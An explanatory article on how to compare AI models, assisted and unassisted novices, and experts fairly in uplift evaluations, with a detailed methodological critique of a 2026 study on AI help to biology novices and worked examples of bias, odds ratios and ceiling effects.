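# Fair comparison of AI models and human participants in uplift evaluations

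## What an uplift evaluation compares

An uplift evaluation is an experiment that measures how much better or worse people do a task with an AI model's help. Researchers give two groups the same task, let one group use the model, leave the other with its usual tools, and compare the scores. Often they also compare the scores of trained specialists and of the model working alone. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies on language models. The studies covered biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, medicine and the social sciences, and had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

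Developers run these evaluations because testing a model by itself leaves out the user. A model can answer exam questions on a subject and still be of little use to a beginner who does not know what to ask or cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The large companies have also made commitments that depend on the results. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, Anthropic to identifying models that significantly help people deploy weapons of mass destruction, and Google to tracking help with serious cyber attacks. "Counterfactual" is the most important word here, because help counts only if the person could not have managed as well without it.

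Governments want to know the same thing before a model spreads. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), which tests companies' models but does not regulate them, described its evaluations as an early warning system. The European Union's AI Act sets evaluation requirements for providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, recommends practices for an audience that includes those providers.

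### The four groups

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot helps people file an income-tax return for a year in which they moved abroad. She recruits 200 people who have never filed such a return, gives each the same folder of payslips and bank statements, and marks every return out of 20 against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a correct answer. Half of the recruits, the *control group*, have ordinary internet access but no chatbot. The other half, the *assisted group*, use the chatbot. She also asks thirty practising tax accountants to complete the return, and their scores form the *expert baseline*. Finally, she gives the chatbot the folder and a written prompt, and marks what it produces. This is a *model-alone run*, because no person helps the chatbot after the prompt.

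Papers often use "control" and "baseline" interchangeably. Paskov and colleagues reserve "control" for the group inside a study against which researchers measure the model's effect, and "baseline" for a reference point that puts the size of that effect in context. The accountants are a baseline in this sense. Without them, the researcher could still find out whether the chatbot helped, but she would have trouble judging whether it helped a lot.

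Not every study has all four groups. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least three (people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model) and don't include experts, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares all four. In a good example from outside biology, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial at the consulting firm BCG with GPT-4, by now an old model. Consultants, most of whom reported no coding experience, attempted 90-minute data-science tasks. The assisted group had ChatGPT, and the control group had Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Both groups got 20 minutes of training in their own tools, and BCG's data scientists did the tasks without generative AI as a benchmark. The researchers designed the tasks so that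 ChatGPT could not solve them without human input at several steps. This was meant to establish in advance that the model could not do the tasks alone, which would otherwise have to be tested with a model-alone run.

### Three comparisons

Say the control group in the tax study averages 9 points out of 20, the assisted group 13, the accountants 17 and the chatbot alone 14.

**Comparing the assisted group with the control group** measures uplift itself, the change that comes from access to the model. In the tax study, the uplift was 4 points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the score of people with the model and H is the score of people without it. In the tax study, U = 13/9, or about 1.4. They argue that the ratio allows comparison across tasks and studies because it has no units. That seems too generous, because the same 4-point gain gives U = 5 if scores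 rise from 1 to 5, but only 1.4 if they rise from 9 to 13. If the control group scores zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a wholly new capability. Anything in the design that holds down the control group's scores will therefore inflate the ratio, so a study should also report both groups' raw scores.

Comparing **assisted participants with experts** tests whether the model can stand in for training. The recruits without the chatbot score 8 points below the accountants and the recruits with it score 4 below, so the chatbot has closed half the gap. In the BCG trial, the assisted consultants beat the control group by 49, 20 and 17 percentage points on coding, statistics and prediction, on a scale that used the data scientists' average as its reference point. Those who already had some coding skill matched the data scientists on coding and statistics,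 but a large gap remained on prediction. When Wiles and colleagues took ChatGPT away and asked technical questions, they found no evidence that the assisted group knew more than the control group. The results therefore support the claim that the model replaced some training while the consultants were using it, but not the broader claim that it turned novices into experts.

**Model alone against people.** This comparison shows whether the person adds anything. In the invented scores, the chatbot alone gets 14 and people using it get 13, so the average recruit would have done better to submit the chatbot's return unchanged. Vaccaro and colleagues measure this with a second ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which divides the score of people using the model by the higher of the scores that people and the model get separately. Here S = 13/14, or about 0.93, and a value below 1 means that the combination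 did worse than the better of the two alone. Without a model-alone run, researchers cannot tell real collaboration from people copying the model's output. Researchers also compare model-alone scores with those of experts (here 14 against 17), and claims of "super-human" performance come from this comparison. The position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviewed 115 human baselines and judged the methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support such claims.

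Evaluators can easily collect the data for one of these comparisons and draw the conclusion of another. In early work with the security firm Trail of Bits, the AI Safety Institute scored language models against experts on the separate steps of a cyber attack, and concluded that models might increase a novice's capability on a limited number of tasks. No novices without a model took part, and the institute acknowledged that its findings rested on expert judgement, with no baseline of unassisted human performance.

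### What randomisation secures

Normally, only the comparison of assisted participants with control participants rests on random assignment. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomised controlled trials. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) defines these as trials in which researchers assign the intervention at random, so that they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the intervention rather than to pre-existing differences.

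Each recruit *i* has two possible scores, Yᵢ(1) with the chatbot and Yᵢ(0) without it, and the chatbot's effect on that recruit is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe both scores, since a person can do this return for the first time only once. But if a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups will on average be alike in numeracy, patience, prior knowledge and every other trait, including those the researcher didn't measure. The control group's mean then estimates what the assisted group would have scored without the chatbot, so the difference between the two means estimates the average effect.

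Researchers can also balance groups deliberately. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports on a study of an unreleased model that ended with 527 usable red teams (participants playing an adversary). Its three groups were meant to have roughly equal proportions of people at each level of experience with language models. This balances one known trait, but random assignment is still needed for the unknown ones.

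Random assignment doesn't protect the comparison with the accountants, because nobody was randomly assigned to spend ten years in tax practice. Accountants differ from the recruits in training, aptitude, interest and quite possibly in how seriously they take an unpaid exercise, and the 4-point gap reflects all of these differences. The researcher could randomly give half of the accountants the chatbot, which would measure uplift among accountants, but they would still be a different population from the recruits. The chatbot itself is even less comparable, since it was never among the participants who could have been assigned to either group. A bigger sample would narrow the error bars around the gap without removing any bias from it. For these two comparisons, the only protection is to make the groups' circumstances as similar as possible and report the differences that remain.

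Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, but it doesn't prevent researchers from treating them differently afterwards. If the assisted group gets two hours and the control group gets one, the difference in their results reflects both the chatbot and the extra hour. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), both groups had the internet, but only the assisted group had language models and training in how to use them, so the result measures the combined effect of the models and the training. Dropout can also make the groups less comparable. Of the 986 consultants in the BCG trial, 487 submitted work, and the comparison remains fair only if the people who dropped out of each group were similar.

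Being offered a model is also different from using it. Some of the tax recruits will never open the chatbot. Comparing everyone by assigned group gives the effect of *offering* access, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect. The effect among those who used the chatbot requires another calculation, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the two effects separately.

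### The six parts of a condition

A group's *condition* is everything the researcher fixes for it except who does the task. It has six parts. When someone compares two groups' scores, a difference between the groups in any of these parts is an *asymmetry*. The tax study could easily contain an asymmetry in each part.

| Part | What it covers | A possible asymmetry in the tax study |
|---|---|---|
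| Literature | What the group may read | Accountants use their firm's paid tax library; recruits have the open web |
| Tools | Software, devices and other aids | The chatbot can run code; the control group has a pocket calculator |
| Instructions | What the task text, prompt or briefing tells the group | The prompt asks the chatbot to check for double taxation; people see only the form |
| Time | How long the group may work | Accountants get one hour; recruits get an afternoon |
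| Attempts | How many tries the group has, and which one counts | The researcher keeps the best of ten chatbot returns; each person files once |
| Grading | Who marks, by which rubric, and how blanks and refusals score | Software marks the chatbot's returns; a tax inspector marks everyone else's |

In a *matched comparison*, the groups differ only in the factor whose effect the researcher wants to measure. For uplift, that factor is access to the model, so all other tools should be the same. If the groups also differ in another part of the setup, the resulting bias depends on how much that part matters for the score, which a short formula can express.

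The biology trial is an example of a properly specified condition. Its control group could read search results, public databases, preprints, online textbooks and discussion forums, but could not post in the forums or ask anyone for help by email or chat. Participants worked on laptops and phones supplied by the study, with firewalls blocking all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. They had scheduled four-hour sessions five days a week for eight weeks, or about 160 hours in total. Many published evaluations give far less detail. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that the reports developers publish with their models don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a planning exercise. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for model evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025),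 asks developers who cite a human baseline to state the participants' time, tools and incentives, and to describe how their test differed from the model's.

Some of the six parts call for more strictness than others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments that includes the UK and the US, distinguishes how answers are judged from how they are produced. Scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should always be comparable. Prompts and settings may vary with the purpose, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. The guidance concerns comparisons between models, but the distinction applies to people too. An accountant and a chatbot may need differently worded instructions to do their best work, but their answers should be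 marked with the same rubric.

### Competing definitions of uplift

A fair match also depends on what "uplift" means, and organisations define it differently. RAND broadly defines a human uplift study as one that measures how access to a model, or use of it, affects human performance on a task, relative to status quo tools such as internet search. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute used a narrower definition, which covered how "bad actors" might use AI systems to carry out harmful tasks in real life. Both definitions use existing tools as the baseline, but they differ in the people and tasks they cover. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, OpenAI rarely uses the word and has applied it to the change in performance from one model version to the next, without human participants.

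The same paper prefers the term "treatment effect", since "uplift" presupposes an improvement. The objection is reasonable, as the AI Safety Institute itself warned that language models are frequently wrong and may even make a novice less capable. But "uplift" is now the established term, and it does no harm if it means the *change* in people's performance that access to a model causes, relative to the tools they would otherwise use. That change can be zero or negative. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now also defines uplift studies against a status quo and without reference to misuse, even though the UK is a member.

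Under the broad definition, the tax researcher wants to know what happens when ordinary filers get the chatbot as it is sold. The control group should have whatever such filers actually use, and if the chatbot refuses to discuss an offshore account, the refusal should count in the score because it is part of how the product works. Under the misuse definition, she would be asking about a determined tax evader. She cannot recruit any, so her participants have to stand in for them, and she must raise their effort and equalise it between the two groups. Researchers consulted by McCaslin and colleagues pointed out that people in threat scenarios are often highly motivated and persistent, and that pay should produce similar motivation in participants. A control group that gives up after an hour would make the chatbot look more dangerous than it is. A study of the most that a model could contribute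 may also need a version without safeguards, because refusals would make the score understate the uplift. Uplift in OpenAI's sense involves no control group, and the prompts, tools and grading have to stay the same from one model version to the next.

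## A study in which models and participants worked under different conditions

In February 2026, researchers at Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley released *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, Christina Knight and colleagues. ("In silico" tasks are done on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge can serve harmful as well as useful purposes.) The study had all four groups, with biology novices in the control and assisted groups. It found that access to models greatly improved novices' scores, that assisted novices beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline, and that models alone often beat the assisted novices. Each finding compares a different pair of groups, and some pairs worked under much more similar conditions than others. The paper discloses most of the differences,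 some only in an appendix, in enough detail to estimate how several of them could have affected the scores.

### Participants and tasks

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people in two cohorts. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and communications, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), could program in Python, and typically did one long task each. The researchers classed everyone as a biology novice based on self-reported background, but one control participant wrote in their notes that they had drawn on past laboratory work. Some people in both cohorts had previously evaluated language models or written prompts for them, so they may have used the models better than a typical novice would.

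The tasks came from eight benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Six of them consist of separate questions, 206 in total. Participants had to select every correct statement from a list in three of these: the Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The other three were LAB-Bench, World Class Biology and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of very hard academic questions. The STEM cohort worked on three coding tasks from the seventh benchmark, the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench), and on the eighth, Long-Form Virology, a design problem with a two-hour learning period and six parts that could take 13 hours in total.

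The researchers randomly assigned members of the STEM cohort to work with or without models, while the ten people in the other cohort alternated between the two from task to task. Alternation removes differences in ability between the groups, because the same people are in both. But people keep what they learn from a model when they return to the control condition, which could raise the control scores and make the uplift look smaller. Because they worked in both conditions, these ten people also produced all the human results on six of the eight benchmarks, apart from the expert baselines. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes this study and the eight-week laboratory trial as "two new RCTs", but only the STEM half of this study used random assignment.

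### What each group could use

Control participants could use any source of information except language models. They searched the web through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The assisted group had a tool that gave access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models. Newer models have since surpassed all of these. The tool also included Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, but participants could make only one Deep Research request an hour. Both groups had the same time limit for each task. Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it, and they could stop early if they had made no real progress since the previous checkpoint.

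The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, so their tools were close to the control group's. For the model-alone runs on the separate questions, Zhang and colleagues report *zero-shot* prompting, which gives the model no worked examples. They posed and scored these questions with the standard multiple-choice functions of Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute. On Long-Form Virology, they gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 web access and tools, and ran each model ten times on each part. The assisted group's models overlapped with these four but were not the same.

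### The main results

Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and a dash marks a score that the paper's text doesn't state.

| Benchmark | Control group | Assisted group | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 |
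| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | – | 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | – | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |

The assisted group outscored the control group on seven of the eight benchmarks, all except Long-Form Virology. After pooling the benchmarks and adjusting for variability, Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

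The abstract, which also appears on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The body of the paper gives this interval for an *odds ratio*, which differs from a ratio of accuracies. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). The control group's accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, so accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.5. With the control group's accuracy held at 5%, the confidence interval for this factor is about 2.4 to 5.3.

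The ratio of scores and the odds ratio are fairly close when scores are low, but they diverge as scores rise. On the "Fragment" task, the assisted group scored 4.7 times as high as the control group, but the odds ratio was about 17.5. *From Protocol to Pipette* repeats the headline result as "roughly 4x more accurate", which is the natural way to read the abstract. The mistake is small here, since a factor of 3.5 is still a very large uplift, but it would be serious in a study where the control group got half the questions right.

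Where models helped most also depends on whether gains are measured as ratios or in points. The paper's introduction calls the roughly fourfold gain on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test the most extreme case. The Virology Capabilities Test shows a larger ratio, 5.4, but a smaller gain in points, 23 compared with 31.

### People and models on the long virology task

Comparisons between people and models are least secure on Long-Form Virology, where the groups differed in their literature, their instructions and their grading.

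The researchers gave both human groups the published paper that documents the method behind the task. The models got descriptions of the parts, web access and tools, but had to find the literature themselves. This difference favours people, but perhaps not by much, because Zhang and colleagues report that the models consistently located and cited appropriate papers. Searching still takes up part of a run, though, and the papers the models found may not have included the one that participants received. A fair estimate of the effect would need a second set of model runs with the paper supplied.

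Both the assisted and control groups were given the key paper, so supplying it doesn't bias the comparison between them. But part of a model's usefulness to a novice is finding the right source, and the comparison doesn't measure this. The study's result therefore applies to people who already have the paper and need to understand and apply it.

The human version of Part 6 accidentally omitted a required section of the prompt, which accounted for 3 of the 10 rubric criteria. The researchers therefore graded people on the remaining 7 criteria and models on all 10. Dropping the three criteria for people was reasonable, because they would otherwise have lost points for not answering a question they weren't asked. However, it put the Part 6 scores of people and models on different scales.

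Suppose each of the 10 criteria counts equally and a model meets 7 of them, so its reported score is 0.7. Its score on the shorter rubric depends on how many of the three dropped criteria it met. If it met *k* criteria in total and *j* of those were dropped, its new score is (*k* − *j*) / 7.

| Dropped criteria the model had met | Score on 10 criteria | Score on 7 criteria | Change in the six-part average |
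|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 7/7 = 1.00 | +0.050 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 6/7 = 0.86 | +0.026 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 5/7 = 0.71 | +0.002 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 4/7 = 0.57 | −0.021 |

The reported score could thus become anything from 4/7 to 7/7, a range of 0.43. Part 6 is one of six parts, so if the parts count equally, the model's overall average could vary by about 0.07, rising by up to 0.05 from the reported value or falling by about 0.02. This is enough to reverse a close result between people and models, but not to overcome a large gap.

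Zhang and colleagues note that strict parity would require regrading the models' answers on seven criteria or collecting the data again. Regrading would take much less work, since the answers already exist and only the marks on each criterion matter. It wouldn't make the comparison fully equal, because the models would still have worked from a fuller prompt. An extra instruction can direct attention to a part of the problem that also matters for the other seven criteria, or it can take up effort that would have gone into them. The differences in prompt and grading don't affect uplift, since the assisted and control groups saw the same shortened prompt and were graded on the same seven criteria.

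The largest distortion probably comes from the study's scoring of refusals as zero. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. If two models refuse every prompt, the average of the four cannot exceed (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, even if the other two are perfect. Both the control group, which scored 0.582, and the assisted group, which scored 0.534, would therefore have beaten the average model.

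The paper's appendix reports that the assisted group outscored the average model on this task. It says this happened on only two benchmarks, but the main text also reports it for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and Humanity's Last Exam, which makes three. Scoring refusals as zero is right for a test of the models as sold, but here it makes the average a poor guide to what the models could do. Readers can see this only because the paper discloses that two models mostly refused.

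### People and models on Humanity's Last Exam

On most benchmarks, the best model alone scored higher than people using models. Zhang and colleagues identify Humanity's Last Exam as the main exception, with scores of 0.278 for people using models, 0.211 for the best model alone and 0.107 for the average model. They suggest that repeated exchanges between a person and a model are particularly valuable on less structured, open-ended tasks.

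The difference in conditions could explain the gap in several other ways. Participants had up to four hours for each question, could search the web, and could compare several models' answers to the same question. The models, as far as the paper reports, answered a zero-shot prompt without any of this. A model with web search and several hours might have closed the gap without a person's help. The control group also had the web and four hours but scored lower than the assisted group, so search and time without a model cannot account for the whole 0.278. The combination of search, time and several models might, and the study has no group that would separate its effect from that of human judgement.

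Some participants also found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench, where participants could find only a few questions, and asked people not to look at the answers. Anyone who saw a posted answer had an advantage over a model without web access, though the same questions could have been in the model's training data. Since both human groups could search the web, leaked answers are a bigger problem for the comparison with models than for the measurement of uplift. If they affected uplift, they probably reduced it, because a control participant who finds the answer no longer needs a model.

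The answer format may have differed too. One table in the paper lists Humanity's Last Exam as single-choice, but the appendix lists it as short-answer. According to the paper, models working alone had to identify every correct statement on the separate-question benchmarks. If that included Humanity's Last Exam, the models had a harder test. With five options, a guesser has a 20% chance of picking the one correct answer, but only about a 3% chance of marking all five statements correctly as true or false. The paper doesn't resolve this, and it could matter as much as the time limit.

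Even under identical conditions, the result would be weak support for a general claim about the value of human involvement, because the study used only 18 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with one participant assigned to each. A score of 0.278 corresponds to five correct answers out of 18. The lead of 0.067 over the best model amounts to little more than one question, and it is smaller than the standard error of a proportion of 0.278 from 18 independent answers, which is about 0.11.

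### Novices and experts

The claim that assisted novices outperformed experts has attracted the most attention, but the two groups differed in three ways: the experts had training, and the novices had models and more time. Experts got 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices got up to 90 minutes on the Virology, Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology Capabilities Tests, which is three to six times as long.

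The assisted novices led the experts on two of these three tests, by 0.055 and 0.103, and trailed by 0.072 on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The novices' extra time could have contributed to both leads, and it makes the experts' win more impressive. How much it contributed depends on what the experts would have done with another hour. Zhang and colleagues found that control participants' scores stayed largely flat over time, which suggests that extra time helps novices little without a model. One of these participants, working on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, wrote that the available sources were far too complex to understand. An expert who can follow the sources may gain a good deal from reading another paper or redoing a calculation.

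Participants recorded a best guess every 30 minutes, so the study already has the data to compare the groups under more similar time limits. Comparing the assisted group's answers at the first checkpoint with the experts' final answers would give both groups at most half an hour. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the assisted group's scores improved over the session, so its lead of 0.103 over the experts would probably shrink. The paper plots scores over time, but its comparison with experts uses the novices' final scores.

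The experts also worked without models, because the study was designed to test whether novices with models could match unassisted specialists. The difference in tools is therefore the factor under study, and the time limit is what makes the comparison uneven. The comparison cannot establish that training no longer matters, because experts with models might have scored even higher.

None of this affects the measured uplift, which is the difference between the assisted and control groups. The comparison with the experts could change only if their time limit changed, and that would not alter the uplift.

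### The assisted and control groups

The two novice groups had the same questions, time limits, grading and web access. The remaining differences are smaller, and some work in opposite directions.

Participants knew which condition they were in. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that expectations could have biased the results and note that a language model has no placebo. The design may have strengthened those expectations. After every task, the feedback form asked control participants which obstacles they thought a model would have helped them overcome. The ten people who alternated between conditions answered this question repeatedly over two months, each time shortly before getting the models back. They may have put less effort into the tasks without them.

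Pay could have had a similar effect. Participants earned $28 an hour on the separate questions and $50 an hour on the coding tasks. Most of the people who did the written tasks were in-person staff who got no bonus for correct answers. The researchers cite this as a reason to trust that nobody in the control group secretly used a model, since cheating would not have raised their pay. But the lack of a bonus also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question. Control participants could also stop after half an hour without progress, and someone without a model is more likely to reach that point. If they stopped when further work would have helped, the study overstates the uplift.

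Secret use of models would have the opposite effect by raising the control group's scores. The study's platform logged every call to the models it hosted, but the researchers concede that participants could have used other models elsewhere. What participants learned from models in earlier tasks would also have narrowed the gap.

The assisted condition changed during the study. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through data collection, and the researchers made it available immediately. This reflects how people use models in practice, but it means the measured uplift is an average over two slightly different sets of tools. Only 11% of participants used the new model, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

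Scores of 0.051 and 0.277 on the same test are too far apart for these problems to explain most of the difference. Low effort in the control group might account for a few percentage points, but it is hard to see how it could account for 23. There is therefore much better support for the conclusion that these models substantially helped these novices on most of the tasks than for the comparisons with experts or with models alone. The exact size of the uplift is less certain. It is also less certain how well the result would generalize to other novices, since most of the benchmark results come from ten people.

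### Tests and conjectures

The study tested whether novices scored higher with models than without them, and whether the arrival of Claude Opus 4 changed the results. The researchers also proposed several explanations after seeing the scores, but the study's design couldn't test them.

The most important of these is about the missing uplift on Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that supplying the key paper meant participants had to interpret literature rather than search for it, which left less for the models to contribute. This fits a comment from one control participant, who felt that a model was less necessary here than on other tasks because there was little information to retrieve. The hypothesis is also plausible in itself, since finding the right paper can take hours.

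However, the supplied paper wasn't the only difference between Long-Form Virology and the other benchmarks. Long-Form Virology was by far the longest task, its parts had to be done in sequence, and the study lists only 15 participants for it. The results also varied by part. The groups scored the same on Part 1, the assisted group did significantly better on Part 4, and the control group did better on Parts 2, 3 and 5. The supplied paper could explain this pattern if Part 4 depended on it least, but so could chance or poor advice from the models on some parts. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or a moderate harm, so the lack of a significant overall difference doesn't show that the models had no effect.

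Testing the conjecture would require four groups, one for each combination of having or lacking the paper and having or lacking models. If the paper reduces uplift, models should improve performance more among participants without the paper than among those with it. The existing data cannot test this because only the models attempted the task without the paper.

The same caution applies to the suggestions that people add particular value on open-ended questions and that assisted novices scored lower than models alone because they used the models poorly. Poor use may well explain part of the gap in scores, but where the two groups also had different prompts, time or answer formats, the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the users.

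Short accounts of the study tend to report the comparisons without the conditions. A summary by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, keeps some of the hedging, saying that the supplied paper "likely" reduced the benefit of the models. But it reports that assisted novices exceeded experts on several benchmarks, and that the best model often outperformed assisted novices, without mentioning the experts' shorter time limit, the different rubrics or the zero scores for refusals. *From Protocol to Pipette* also repeats the comparison with experts without the time limits. It would be more accurate, and only slightly longer, to say that on two tests of practical biological knowledge, novices with several models and up to 90 minutes per question outscored experts who had no models and at most 30 minutes.

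## Working out which differences bias the result

After listing the differences between two groups, evaluators still have to work out how much each one matters. Some differences handicap the side that won anyway, some cancel each other out, and some affect both groups alike. How to sort them depends on whether the study compares a model with people or one group of people with another.

### Comparing a model with people

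Let M(x) be a model's average score under condition x, and H(x) the average score of a group of people under condition x. Suppose the model worked under condition m and the people under condition h. Choose a common condition, c, under which both could have worked. Then

M(m) − H(h) = [M(c) − H(c)] + [M(m) − M(c)] − [H(h) − H(c)]

The observed gap equals the gap under the common condition, plus what the model gains from its own condition, minus what people gain from theirs. The equation always holds because M(c) and H(c) cancel on the right. It separates the gap the researcher wants to know from two gains she can try to measure or estimate.

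In the tax study, the chatbot alone scored 14 out of 20 and the accountants 17, an observed gap of −3. Suppose the researcher kept the best of ten returns from the chatbot, while each accountant filed once with the help of a paid tax library. As the common condition, take one attempt with only the open web. If the chatbot would average 11 under that condition and the accountants 16, then

−3 = (11 − 16) + (14 − 11) − (17 − 16) = −5 + 3 − 1

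The extra attempts raised the chatbot's score by 3 points and the library raised the accountants' score by 1 point, so the observed gap understates the accountants' lead by 2 points. If the library had also added 3 points, the two biases would have cancelled out, and the observed gap would have been correct by coincidence.

The corrected gap depends on the common condition c. If everyone had one attempt and the library, and the library raised the chatbot's single-attempt score from 11 to 13, the gap would be −4. Neither −5 nor −4 is the "true" gap, so a researcher who reports a corrected gap has to state its common condition.

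Usually M(c) or H(c) is unknown, but the direction of the bias may be clear. The accountants won even though the chatbot had ten attempts, so giving both sides one attempt could only widen their lead. The library favoured the accountants, and removing that advantage could reverse the result if it was worth more than 3 points to them. The asymmetries to investigate first are therefore those that favour the winner and could plausibly have an effect as large as the gap. Estimating their effects together is safer than adding up separate estimates, because ten attempts may help the chatbot less when it also has the library.

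*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes a grammar test on which people outperformed language models until the models, like the people, were given some preparation.

### Comparing two groups of people

In an uplift study, any difference that the researcher creates between the assisted and control groups, apart from access to the model, biases the estimate. A feature that both groups share doesn't bias it, but can change which uplift the study measures.

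*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes *internal validity* (whether access to the model caused the difference in scores) from *external validity* (which people, tasks and settings the result applies to). The paper recommends reading a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, not about the effects of AI in general.

Take the four-group experiment that would test whether supplying the key paper reduced uplift on the long virology task. Suppose a researcher ran it with random assignment and got these invented average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

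| | Control | Assisted | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper not supplied | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Paper supplied | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Effect of the paper | 0.26 | 0.05 | |

Both uplift figures are unbiased. The 0.25 applies to people who have to find the paper themselves, and the 0.04 to people who already have it. The difference between them, 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21, is called an *interaction*, because the effect of the model depends on the paper. The paper's effect depends on the model by the same amount (0.05 − 0.26 = −0.21). Here the model and the paper are partial substitutes, so people who have one gain less from the other.

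If only the assisted group gets the paper, the apparent uplift is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. If only the control group gets it, the apparent uplift is 0.55 − 0.56 = −0.01, and a helpful model looks slightly harmful. Neither figure is the uplift for people with the paper or for people without it. Each differs from the uplift without the paper, 0.25, by the paper's effect on the group that received it (0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 and 0.25 − 0.26 = −0.01).

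In the actual study, the researchers measured only the equivalent of the second row.

Differences caused by the model should be treated separately from those introduced by the researcher. If assisted participants choose to work longer because the model keeps giving them new ideas to try, the extra time is part of the uplift, but an extra hour allowed by the researcher is not. A study should therefore report both the time limit and the time participants spent.

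### Ceiling and floor effects

An uplift of 0.04 suggests that the model helps little when people have the paper, but the test could be failing to measure a larger benefit. A *ceiling effect* occurs when people score so high without the model that there is little left to gain. If the control group scores 0.96, no model can add more than 0.04. A *floor effect* occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone scores zero with or without help, so even a useful model shows almost no uplift.

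A control score of 0.56 can leave little room for uplift. Suppose the rubric has 25 equally weighted criteria. The paper contains direct answers to 14 of them, and everyone who has it meets those 14. Another 10 are too hard for any participant, even with the model. The control group then scores 14/25 = 0.56, and the assisted group can meet at most one more criterion, for a score of 15/25 = 0.60, so the test can record an uplift of at most 0.04. This limit would be visible in the scores on individual criteria but not in the average.

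A pilot study can identify criteria that everyone or no one meets before the main study. Partial credit also helps. On the biology tests that required participants to select every correct statement, a single mistake meant no credit for the question. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections a participant would have had to add or remove to reach the correct answer. The assisted group was closer to the correct answers at every checkpoint by this measure too, so the uplift was not just due to all-or-nothing marking.

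Even without a ceiling or floor, the choice of scale can determine whether uplift seems to grow or shrink. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.70 without the paper and from 0.90 to 0.97 with it. With the paper, the uplift falls from 0.20 to 0.07 if it is measured as a difference in probability, but rises from 2.3 to 3.6 if it is measured as an odds ratio.

Uri Simonsohn explains in *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (2017), on the research-methods blog Data Colada, that in a logit regression, which models the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, an interaction's estimated coefficient can be positive when its effect on the probability of that outcome is negative. Because the sign can depend on the scale, researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. If a decision depends on how many more people would succeed, percentage points are the natural choice.

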